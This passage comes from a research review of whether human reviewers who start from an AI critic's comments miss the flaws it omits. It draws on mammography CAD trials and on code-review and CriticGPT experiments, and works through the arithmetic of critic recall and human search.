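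Both conditions used software, so this experiment cannot show how many cancers the same people would have found unaided. Kunar also discarded about 14% of the responses, mostly because they were implausibly fast. Paid volunteers viewing a thousand images have less reason to search carefully than a radiologist reading a patient's scan.

One theory is that bright marks on an image pull the eye away from everything else. If so, a written message beside the image should do less harm. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this with 152 non-experts in four versions of the experiment. The message read "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In two versions it appeared only with suspicious images, and in the other two the remaining images were explicitly marked as clear.

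Overall, people missed more cancers on images without a warning, so attention-grabbing marks cannot be the whole explanation. The gap was larger when the software gave an all-clear than when it showed nothing. By analogy, a critique that ends with "no other issues found" could discourage further searching more than one that ends without such a statement, although this experiment did not involve critiques. However, in the version that showed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images only, people missed more cancers with the warning than without it, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also had no comparison group that saw no messages.

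Warnings about the software may help if they are strong enough. In Kunar and Watson's *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a strong warning reduced over-reliance but a milder one had no effect.

### Rare targets and second targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without any software. Kunar describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people seem to give up sooner on each image and to need more evidence before they report a target.

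Rarity may affect professionals too. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, and later showed all 100 to six radiologists in one session. Kunar reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening. Kunar and colleagues report that readers missed fewer when half of the cases had cancer. But they also cite clinical studies that found little or no effect of rarity, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

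A good critic makes flaws rarer among the answers it doesn't flag. In the earlier example, 40% of all answers had a flaw, but only 12.9% of the unflagged answers did. If reviewers responded to rarity as people did in the laboratory experiment, they would miss roughly twice the share of flaws at 12.9% as at 40%, even if the critic had no other influence on them. With a better critic, they would miss an even larger share. However, it is unclear whether the effect of rarity adds to the critic's other influence. When Kunar and colleagues had people search for several kinds of mass with the help of marks, rarity made no difference.

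Radiologists also describe an effect called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes a reader less likely to find a second in the same image. The reader may feel satisfied and stop looking, as the name suggests, or may keep looking and still miss the second abnormality. Researchers can test for the effect by adding an artificial nodule to a chest X-ray and checking whether readers then miss a real abnormality that they would otherwise have reported.

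A model-written critique gives the human checker the first finding. The CAD experiments here do not show whether a correct mark on one cancer makes a reader miss another in the same woman, and Kunar's images never contained more than one cancer. This gap matters more for critiques than for screening. A single suspicious spot is enough to call a woman back, and further tests may reveal the rest, but fixing one bug in a program leaves any others in place.

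### A large trial in which screening improved

The Swedish trial assigned women at random to mammography screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the reading procedure. In the AI group, software gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists looked at the images first without the software's marks and then with them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's images without AI.

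Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The AI also reduced the amount of reading by 44%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). This is strong evidence that screening with AI, taken as a whole, worked better than the usual screening.

The percentages need careful interpretation because researchers learn of a missed cancer only if it is diagnosed later. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. The number diagnosed between screenings was only about 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI (1.55 versus 1.76), which could be chance. The higher percentage with AI therefore mostly reflects extra cancers found at screening, some of which might not have caused symptoms for years, if ever.

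Even if the improvement is real, it does not show that readers searched unmarked areas as well as before. Suppose the software marks 80% of cancers (r = 0.8), and readers without it would find 81% of those cancers and 45% of the ones it leaves unmarked. They would find 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 73.8% of all cancers, as in the comparison group. At least two very different outcomes would then produce the trial's 80.5%.

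| Invented scenario | Marked cancers found | Unmarked cancers found | All cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 81% | 45% | 73.8% |
| With software, search gets worse | 95% | 22.5% | 80.5% |
| With software, search stays the same | 89.4% | 45% | 80.5% |

In the second row, readers miss half of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found, but the share of all cancers they find still rises by almost 7 points. If they had searched as well as before while accepting 95% of the correct marks, they would have found 85% of the cancers.

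Software can improve cancer detection overall even when it misses many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), the software marked only 16 of 31 difficult cancers, but 19 radiologists identified 42% of the cancers with it and 32% without it. They also called back 24% of healthy cases with it, compared with 17% without it.

The Swedish trial also changed several things at once, because the software both marked suspicious spots and decided how many radiologists read each case. Cases with low scores had one reader instead of two, so radiologists could have missed more cancers in them even without automation bias. To better estimate how the marks affect search, researchers could run the software on the comparison group's images afterwards, identify the cancers it would not have marked, and compare how many such cancers each group found.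 They would still have to account for the missing second reader.

### Where the comparison with critiques breaks down

A CAD mark gives a location, sometimes with a size or a score, but no reasons. A model-written critique includes reasons that the reviewer can follow or test, which should make its false alarms easier to reject than false CAD marks. But a fluent explanation of a bug that doesn't exist might also persuade someone who would have ignored a mark alone. When the critic misses a flaw, the reviewer has no argument to check, so the mammography results may apply better to omission errors than to commission errors.

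A screening mammogram usually consists of four images, which a reader can view all at once, so even someone who concentrates on the marks may notice an unmarked tumour. A program can run to hundreds of files, and a reviewer cannot notice a bug in a file they never open. Some flaws also have no single location, such as a missing permission check, or two functions that each work alone but fail together. These differences could make u lower in code review than in radiology.

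Other differences favour the code reviewer, who can run the program, write a test or come back to it the next day. If bugs in AI-written code are much more common than cancers in screening, the tendency to miss rare targets should also affect code reviewers less, at least until critics become good enough to make the remaining bugs rare.

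## Do code reviewers who start from a model's comments miss what it left out?

They probably do, but the evidence is limited. In the most direct experiment, developers who started from GPT-4's comments found about half of the seeded flaws, the same share as developers who had no comments. GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% of the flaws on average, which suggests the developers found only about 14–22% of the ones it missed. The experiment was small, and an earlier one that used a human colleague's comments found a smaller effect or none. Current review models miss fewer bugs than older models did, but the bugs they miss tend to be harder.

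### An experiment with 29 developers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, used six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, each in a Java and a Python version. They seeded a total of 48 flaws across the twelve versions, which ranged from 75 to 528 lines. The flaws included duplicated code, documentation that did not match the program, and errors of logic. The researchers avoided flaws that a reviewer would spot immediately, such as bugs that crash the program.

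The 29 reviewers had all worked as professional developers and had programmed for 11 years on average. Each was meant to review three programs, one in each of three conditions, but only 18 contributed all three reviews. In one condition, they started with no comments. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, which, unlike OpenAI's CriticGPT, had no special training as a critic. In the third, they started from a complete list of the seeded flaws. The researchers wrote this list, had GPT-4 reword it, and told the reviewers it was generated automatically. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

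| | No comments | GPT-4's comments | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually all |
| Issues on the list reviewers received | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the finished review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

(An issue is anything a reviewer reported, seeded or not. All rows but the first are averages per review.)

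Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments handed in longer reviews, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the seeded flaws, 1.8 for other issues that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 for other issues that GPT-4 raised. In one comment, GPT-4 called a method's logic sound and suggested that explanatory comments might help, but it missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

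Reviewers with comments also took longer on average, though the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. So rushing does not explain the flaws they missed. They had to read and check the comments as well as the code, which fits the idea that verifying a critique competes with searching for other flaws.

### How many of the omitted flaws did reviewers find?

Tufano and colleagues did not report u, the share of GPT-4's missed flaws that reviewers found, but the formula for the assisted reviewer gives an estimate. With a critic recall of 42% and a total of 50%:

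0.42·a + 0.58·u = 0.50

If reviewers kept every correct comment (a = 1), they found about 14% of the flaws that GPT-4 missed (u). On average they kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, and if the same share holds for the seeded flaws, u is about 22%. The 14% figure may be closer, because the 89% includes trivial comments and reviewers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it. If GPT-4 and an unaided reviewer had worked separately and pooled their findings, they would have found 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50, or about 71%, of the seeded flaws.

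These figures are rough because the equation combines a median (50%) with a mean (42%). If reviewers with GPT-4's comments found 55% on average, u would be between 22% and 30%.

The sample is also small, as Tufano and colleagues acknowledge. After adjusting for the program and the reviewer's experience, they estimate that GPT-4's comments had almost no effect on the odds of finding a seeded flaw, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. A reviewer who would find 50% of the flaws alone could therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the comments. The 71% from independent work is just outside that range. Their statistical model appears to treat flaws in the same review as separate observations, so the true range is probably wider.

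A more basic objection is that GPT-4 may have missed the harder flaws. This could explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If reviewers with GPT-4's comments were as good at finding the omitted flaws as unaided reviewers were, then unaided reviewers must have found the flagged flaws as often as the other group kept them, because both groups found the same total. Unaided reviewers would therefore have found 89–100% of the flaws GPT-4 flagged and only 14–22% of the rest. That would be an extreme split, given that the researchers had deliberately excluded obvious flaws.

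The 89% figure also fits poorly with other evidence that people and GPT-4 notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo reviewed files from 179 real code changes and raised only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had asked for. Of its 1,290 comments, 1,189 matched nothing that a human reviewer had raised, although about 40% of a sample of these were meaningful. People at work don't write down everything they notice, so the 10% may understate the overlap, but it is far below 89%.

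A milder split seems more likely. If unaided reviewers found 70% of the flagged flaws, they found about 36% of the others, and independent work would have yielded 63% in total. u would then fall from 36% to around 14–22%, which is still a substantial drop.

### Did reviewers stop looking elsewhere?

Tufano and colleagues concluded that reviewers mostly focused on the places the comments pointed to. Reviewers commented on 484 distinct lines when they started without comments, 407 when they started with the complete list, and 371 when they started with GPT-4's comments. In one program, three unaided reviewers found eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three reviewers with GPT-4's comments found three such issues.

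The lower total is weaker evidence than it looks. The number of lines covered per review did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the lower total means that different reviewers commented on the same lines. They would do this even if they searched the rest of the program as thoroughly as before, because they had all kept comments from the same list.

In the table, reviewers with the complete list added an average of 5.6 issues of their own. Unaided reviewers reported an average of 7.7 issues. About two of those were seeded flaws (half of the average of four per program), so they found roughly 5.7 others. By this measure, the complete list barely reduced people's own searching. Reviewers with GPT-4's comments added 4.7 issues, and some of the difference may be issues that GPT-4 had already raised.

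Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments apparently kept looking for other issues but rarely found important ones. By the earlier calculation, only about 0.3 to 0.5 of the 4.7 issues they added were seeded flaws, compared with 2 of the 7.7 issues that unaided reviewers reported. GPT-4's many small suggestions may have led reviewers to look for more small issues, which would be a different problem from skipping the unflagged lines. This explanation is speculative, since the calculation again combines medians and means.

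A single reviewer found as many seeded flaws with GPT-4's comments as without them, but a pair of reviewers could do noticeably worse with them. Two unaided reviewers who each find half of the flaws independently will find 75% between them. If both start from GPT-4's comments, they will find only about 57–64%, because they share the same list and each adds little to it. All these percentages are somewhat too high, since some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

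Tufano and colleagues recommend using automated comments only as a further check after the manual review.

### Comments from a human colleague

An older experiment is more encouraging. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 people, most of them programmers, to review one of two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of one kind and one of another. Half the participants saw a comment, apparently from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs.

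| Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the comment (missing value not handled) | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Same kind as the comment (special case not handled) | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Different kind, first change | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Different kind, second change | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about a missing value made reviewers far more likely to find a second bug of that kind, which they don't usually look for. Spadini and colleagues therefore see comments as helpful reminders. A critique might help in the same way, so u could be higher for flaws that resemble a listed one.

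For bugs of a different kind, participants who saw the comment did slightly worse in both changes, though neither difference was statistically significant. Overall, they found 63% of these bugs, against 71% for participants without the comment. Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would at most have revealed a trivial effect, but that seems too confident. With so few participants, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11, so a moderate loss like the one in Tufano's experiment is still possible.

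The comment in this experiment may also have done less harm than a list of nine comments would. It was a single remark from a colleague, and the participants' task was to continue the review. A list of nine takes longer to check and looks much more like a finished review, so a reviewer may reasonably assume that its writer has checked the whole program.

### Labels and eye movements

No larger replication of Tufano's experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias among the effects on reviewers that controlled and field studies should investigate. Several recent experiments with developers sound similar but test whether a label on the code changes how people review it.

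*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, or about 15 extra seconds on a passage of 25 lines. The length of their eye movements did not change. The researchers take this to mean that the reviewers read those passages no more thoroughly, though many believed they had.

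Extra attention to code labelled with its origin does not show how reviewers treat lines that a critic did not flag, because a critique marks where someone has already found problems. The researchers also did not measure how many bugs people found.

The same goes for a much larger experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 447 Microsoft engineers four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI changed neither the engineers' ratings nor the number of comments they wrote. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the note may not have seemed unusual to them.

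Eye tracking could still show whether reviewers who start from a critique fail to see an unflagged bug or see it and dismiss it. The mammography studies could not establish this. Asking the reviewers would be less reliable. In Yabesi, Amini and colleagues' *An Eye for Trust* (2026), labeling the author as senior or junior changed where 37 students looked in identical code, but the students did not report that the label had influenced them.

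### What happens at work

Developers at work seem harder to persuade than the reviewers in Tufano's experiment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, where developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made. This is not directly comparable to the experiment's 89% acceptance rate, because adopting a suggestion means changing the program, while keeping a comment in a review takes no effort. Still, reviewers may accept less in ordinary work than they did in the experiment.

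It is less clear whether people at work search less. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that the average number of human comments fell from 0.31 to 0.28 after a company introduced a review bot, a drop that could easily be chance. Comment counts are also a poor measure of searching, because a human reviewer has no reason to report a bug that the bot has already reported.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Nearly a third of changes had no human review, which goes further than skimming the lines a model didn't flag. But developers were also producing far more code, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically,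 so workload and policy explain part of the drop.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed stable. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, although developers only reverse a change after someone notices the problem.

### What current review models find and miss

GPT-4's recall is now mainly of historical interest. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The models worked as agents that could search the whole project and run its code. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the changes went into the project, and the other half had gone in undetected.

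The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. These results are from July 2026, and newer models may do better. They are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 42%, because many of Tufano's seeded flaws involved structure or documentation rather than bugs.

The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Some trusted a misleading description of the change, or failed to account for how other parts of the project behaved. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from one large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project to find.

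Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. This figure combines the bugs the agent found with those human reviewers had found on their own. The figure therefore holds only if people would search just as well after reading the agent's comments, which is in doubt.

Their data also allow an estimate of how well unaided people do on the bugs that an agent misses. The best agent missed 28.1% of all the bugs. Human reviewers had caught 10.2 of those 28.1 points, or about 36%, compared with half of the bugs overall. So the agent's misses were indeed harder for people too. (The half is partly a product of how the researchers chose the bugs, and bugs that nobody ever found are missing from the data.)

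If reading the agent's comments reduced people's search in the same proportion as in Tufano's experiment, where it fell from 50% to 14–22%, they would catch about 10–16% of what the agent missed, down from 36%.

| Arrangement | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| People alone | 50% |
| Best agent alone | 71.9% |
| Agent, plus people who search as well as before | 82.1% |
| Agent, plus people who search less (estimate) | about 75–76% |

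The loss is about 6 or 7 points, compared with 21 points in the simplest calculation for GPT-4. Higher recall reduces the loss because it leaves fewer bugs for the reviewer to find alone. But the share of bugs that nobody catches would still rise from about 18% to 24 or 25%, an increase of at least a third.

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that as agents improve, the bugs that only a person would catch become too few to justify mandatory human review. He also argues that people already tend to approve AI-written code without real scrutiny. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and a few other special cases.

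The arithmetic in the first part of the argument is sound. In the example, reviewers add 10 points to what the agent finds if they search as well as before, but only 3 or 4 if they search less. Part of the low value of human review may therefore come from showing people the comments first. People and agents also have different strengths. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs.

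Higher recall could also change how hard people search, but there is little direct evidence on this. In Tufano's experiment, reviewers given the complete list, the equivalent of a perfect critic, still took nearly an hour and added several issues of their own. But they used the list only once and had no chance to learn how good it was. Someone who has worked with a reliable agent for months may well search less.

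A reviewer who starts from an agent's comments could easily overlook the bugs that agents miss. Many of these bugs are not visible in the changed lines, so finding them means opening other files or running the program, and a reviewer who only checks the comments may have no reason to do either.

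## What have experiments with AI critics shown about the people using them?

People report more flaws when a model gives them a critique, mostly because they adopt flaws that the critique lists. The main evidence comes from two OpenAI experiments, published in 2022 and 2024, which used models that are now long out of date. In the 2022 experiment, people who saw critiques found about half as many flaws on their own as people who didn't. This may only mean that the critic had already listed the rest. Neither paper reports how well people found the flaws that the critic missed.

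### Summaries with eight critiques each

Saunders and colleagues ran the 2022 experiment on short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. A model wrote some summaries and people wrote the others, sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw. Contractors then listed as many flaws as they could find. For every summary, one contractor worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from a model. The model had to name a flaw even if the summary was perfect. Contractors could adopt a critique by clicking a button, and they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

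Contractors with critiques reported about 50% more flaws. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but reports of serious flaws also rose. For the misleading summaries, the person who had hidden the flaw checked the contractors' reports.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
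| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The share of valid reports barely changed, but contractors with critiques reported more flaws in total, so their invalid reports rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Some of the invalid reports were probably commission errors.

In an earlier trial, contractors spent just over six minutes on a summary whether they saw eight critiques or none, but they reported 1.31 flaws with the critiques and 0.74 without. Because the critiques added almost no time overall, contractors must have spent less time on something else. They may have read the original passage less carefully, but adopting a critique also saves typing, so the times alone don't show that they searched less for flaws.

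### Did the contractors search less?

Contractors who were shown a model's critiques adopted about as many of them as unaided contractors found flaws, and found about half that many flaws themselves. If unaided contractors found 100 flaws in a set of summaries, contractors with critiques would report about 150, with about 100 adopted from the model and about 50 they found themselves.

Overlap between the flaws the model points out and those contractors would have found themselves could explain this entire drop. A contractor who notices that a summary leaves out the setting, and sees a critique that makes the same point, will probably click the button instead of typing. The flaw then counts as one the model found. The overlap is probably considerable, because Saunders and colleagues trained the critic on critiques written by the same pool of contractors.

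| Share of unaided finds that the critic also lists | Own finds expected if search is unchanged | Own finds observed | Observed as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 25% | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

If there was no overlap, contractors missed half of the flaws they would otherwise have found. If the overlap was 50%, they missed none of them, and if it was higher, the critiques must have improved their search.

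The results for hidden flaws are just as ambiguous. The formula from the first section gives r·a + (1 − r)·u = 0.45. Suppose contractors adopted every correct critique. If the critic flagged about 25% of the hidden flaws, contractors must have found 27% of the rest, the same as the overall unaided rate. If it flagged 45%, they must have found none of the rest. Saunders and colleagues did not report how many it flagged.

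However, they did publish the data, including the hidden flaws and the critiques that contractors saw, adopted or wrote. Someone could therefore take the summaries whose hidden flaw the critic missed and compare how often each group found it. That would measure u and the unaided rate on the same flaws. The margins of error suggest that each group reviewed only about 80 to 100 misleading summaries, so the comparison would reveal only a large drop.

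### CriticGPT and its reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on harder material. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review Python code written by ChatGPT.

To get code with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to insert them. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that makes a list of separate empty lists. A contractor changed it so that every entry was the same list, so editing one entry changes them all. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. A second set of tests used ChatGPT's own bugs, which a contractor had already caught in ordinary work. These were easier for people to find and usually less serious.

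The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took about 50 minutes on a typical review and could run the code and look things up.

For some reviews, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, usually about four, when the reviewer opened it. Reviewers often left a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often edited one or added their own. The deletions show that they did not simply accept whatever CriticGPT wrote. The small number of additions is harder to interpret, because CriticGPT may already have listed the bugs they would have added.

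Other contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether each review missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it included an invented bug or a trivial complaint. People using CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

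If completeness were the share of bugs found, the tie with CriticGPT would mean that reviewers added about as many real bugs to the critiques as they deleted, or r·a + (1 − r)·u ≈ r. Suppose CriticGPT flagged 80 out of 100 bugs. Reviewers who deleted none of them must have found none of the other 20, while reviewers who wrongly deleted 4 must have found 4 of the other 20, making u 20%. In both cases, the reviewers' measurable contribution was removing false alarms, since the total number of bugs caught stayed the same.

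The completeness ratings have a weakness, though, because the raters saw a description of the known bug but had to notice any other omission themselves. If the critic, the reviewer and the rater all overlooked another bug, the review could still count as complete. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may struggle to spot important issues that a critique misses.

The unaided reviewers were also a fairly weak baseline. McAleese and colleagues attribute their lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. People who stop early even when working alone have less searching to give up when given a critique, so more thorough reviewers could lose more than these contractors did.

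### Completeness and invented bugs

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include both a real bug and an invented one. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the program checked only how the file's path began, so a file in a folder with a similar name would pass. But it also exaggerated problems with how the program opened files and reported errors.

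McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques. At the settings tested, CriticGPT commented on between two and five passages on average. Longer critiques were more complete but included more invented or trivial problems. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better trade-off between completeness and such problems than CriticGPT did alone at any of these settings.

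The best critique length depends on how the reviewer responds. Suppose a short critique flags 60 of 100 bugs, and the reviewer keeps all 60 and finds 40% of the rest, for a total of 76. A longer critique flags 75 but raises more false alarms. If the reviewer keeps all 75, finding just one of the other 25 is enough to match the short critique, so the longer one will almost certainly do better. But if the extra false alarms make the reviewer suspicious enough to delete 10% of the correct comments, the reviewer has to find about a third of the 25 unflagged bugs to reach 76, with less time to look.

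McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out properly would require collecting separate data and training a separate model for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

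The two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Suppose it criticised a quarter of all the answers, including every answer that an unaided second contractor would have marked down. Contractors would then mark down 6 of every 25 criticised answers, or 24%, even if the critiques helped them notice nothing new.

CriticGPT probably both picked out worse answers and pointed to problems that people would have overlooked. Some contractors may also have accepted problems it invented. A fairer comparison would have unaided contractors re-rate the answers that CriticGPT criticised. The check provides no evidence on omission errors, since nobody reviewed the answers in which CriticGPT found nothing wrong.

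### Does finding more flaws lead to better choices?

Training from human feedback often requires people to choose the better of two outputs. Critiques have helped less with this than with finding flaws.

Saunders and colleagues first tried to help contractors choose between two summaries, and used the combined judgement of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but model-written critiques improved it only slightly, and that improvement could have been chance. The researchers therefore switched to counting flaws.

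McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Giving them an early critic's critiques of both solutions did not significantly help. The critic struggled to spot the bugs, possibly because the researchers had generated many solutions to get each pair but only one critique per solution.

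This failure is mildly reassuring about automation bias. If the critic missed most of the bugs and contractors had largely stopped searching, they should have done worse with critiques than without, and they did not. But these contractors knew that one of the two solutions was broken, so a critique that found nothing serious could not convince them that both were fine, the way it might in an ordinary review.

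### Newer studies with human reviewers

Several recent studies examine how people respond to a model's help, but most don't measure the flaws the model misses. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) and *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) test whether people follow a model's wrong answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's judgements of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors.

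In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked court filings in debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Half of the students had an assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the relevant documents.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
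|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

(The counts follow from the published detection rates. The other two requirements had no defects.)

Students with the assistant found more defects and took about a quarter less time per requirement. Most of the gain in defects found came from a single requirement. Students had ten minutes per case, and any requirement they had not reached counted as satisfied, so the unaided students may have missed some defects because they ran out of time.

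Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but showed some signs of over-reliance. The researchers counted false alarms and missed defects together, so their results do not give u.

It probably helped that students had to give an answer on every requirement, including those the assistant had marked as satisfied, and could check the quotations it offered as evidence. A critique, by contrast, has no entry for a function in which the critic found nothing wrong, so nothing prompts the reviewer to check that function.

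Two studies of academic peer review suggest that the timing of a critique matters. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a trial at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in which an AI commented on over 20,000 reviews that people had already written. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% updated their reviews, far below the 89% of GPT-4's issues that developers kept in the code-review experiment. But the ICLR reviewers had to reopen finished work, and the comments addressed how clear and useful their reviews were rather than flaws in the papers.

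In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread would be expected if the shared critique anchored their views, but with a single paper it could easily be chance.

### Measuring the search for flaws the critic missed

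McAleese and colleagues could have compared assisted and unaided reviewers on the inserted bugs that CriticGPT failed to mention. They did not report this comparison or release their data.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides public datasets that could fill the gap. They contain long answers to difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban (a constructed language). For flawed answers, experts recorded where the error is, what it is, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that most oversight experiments check only whether a person correctly accepts or rejects an answer. Someone can reject a flawed answer because of an error that isn't there, just as some mammogram readers called back women with cancer after flagging a spot that wasn't the cancer.

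One of the datasets has 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct and a flawed solution. A model drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most with PhDs, rewrote many of them to be more likely to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. The experts also recorded the step where each flawed solution first goes wrong.

In the updated version, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the best model identified this first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. If it served as the critic, its critiques would miss the error in about 59 of them. An experiment could then proceed as follows:

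1. Run the critic once on every solution and save the critiques.
2. Use the experts' notes to identify the solutions whose error the critic missed.
3. Assign reviewers at random to see each solution with or without its critique.
4. Ask them to name the first wrong step.
5. Compare the two groups on the solutions whose error the critic missed.

The last step gives u and the unaided rate on the same flaws. The correct solutions would show how often reviewers accept false alarms. The experiment would need about 170 judgements per group on the 59 solutions, or roughly three per solution, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35%. In practice it would need somewhat more, because judgements of the same solution tend to be similar. At half an hour per judgement, about what doctors spent on each question in the medical dataset, this part would take at least 170 hours of reviewing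 across both groups.

Even experts do not always agree on where an error is. In the surgery answers, one expert saw a problem and the other did not in 479 of 2,383 sentences, or 20%. Faults in explanations are harder still to agree on. The programming dataset includes arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. Programmers identified the same fault in such an argument as the reference expert only 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time. If the programmers mostly failed to notice the fault, a reviewer could easily accept a critique that is right that a program is broken but wrong about which line is at fault. The low agreement could also mean that several descriptions of the fault were reasonable.

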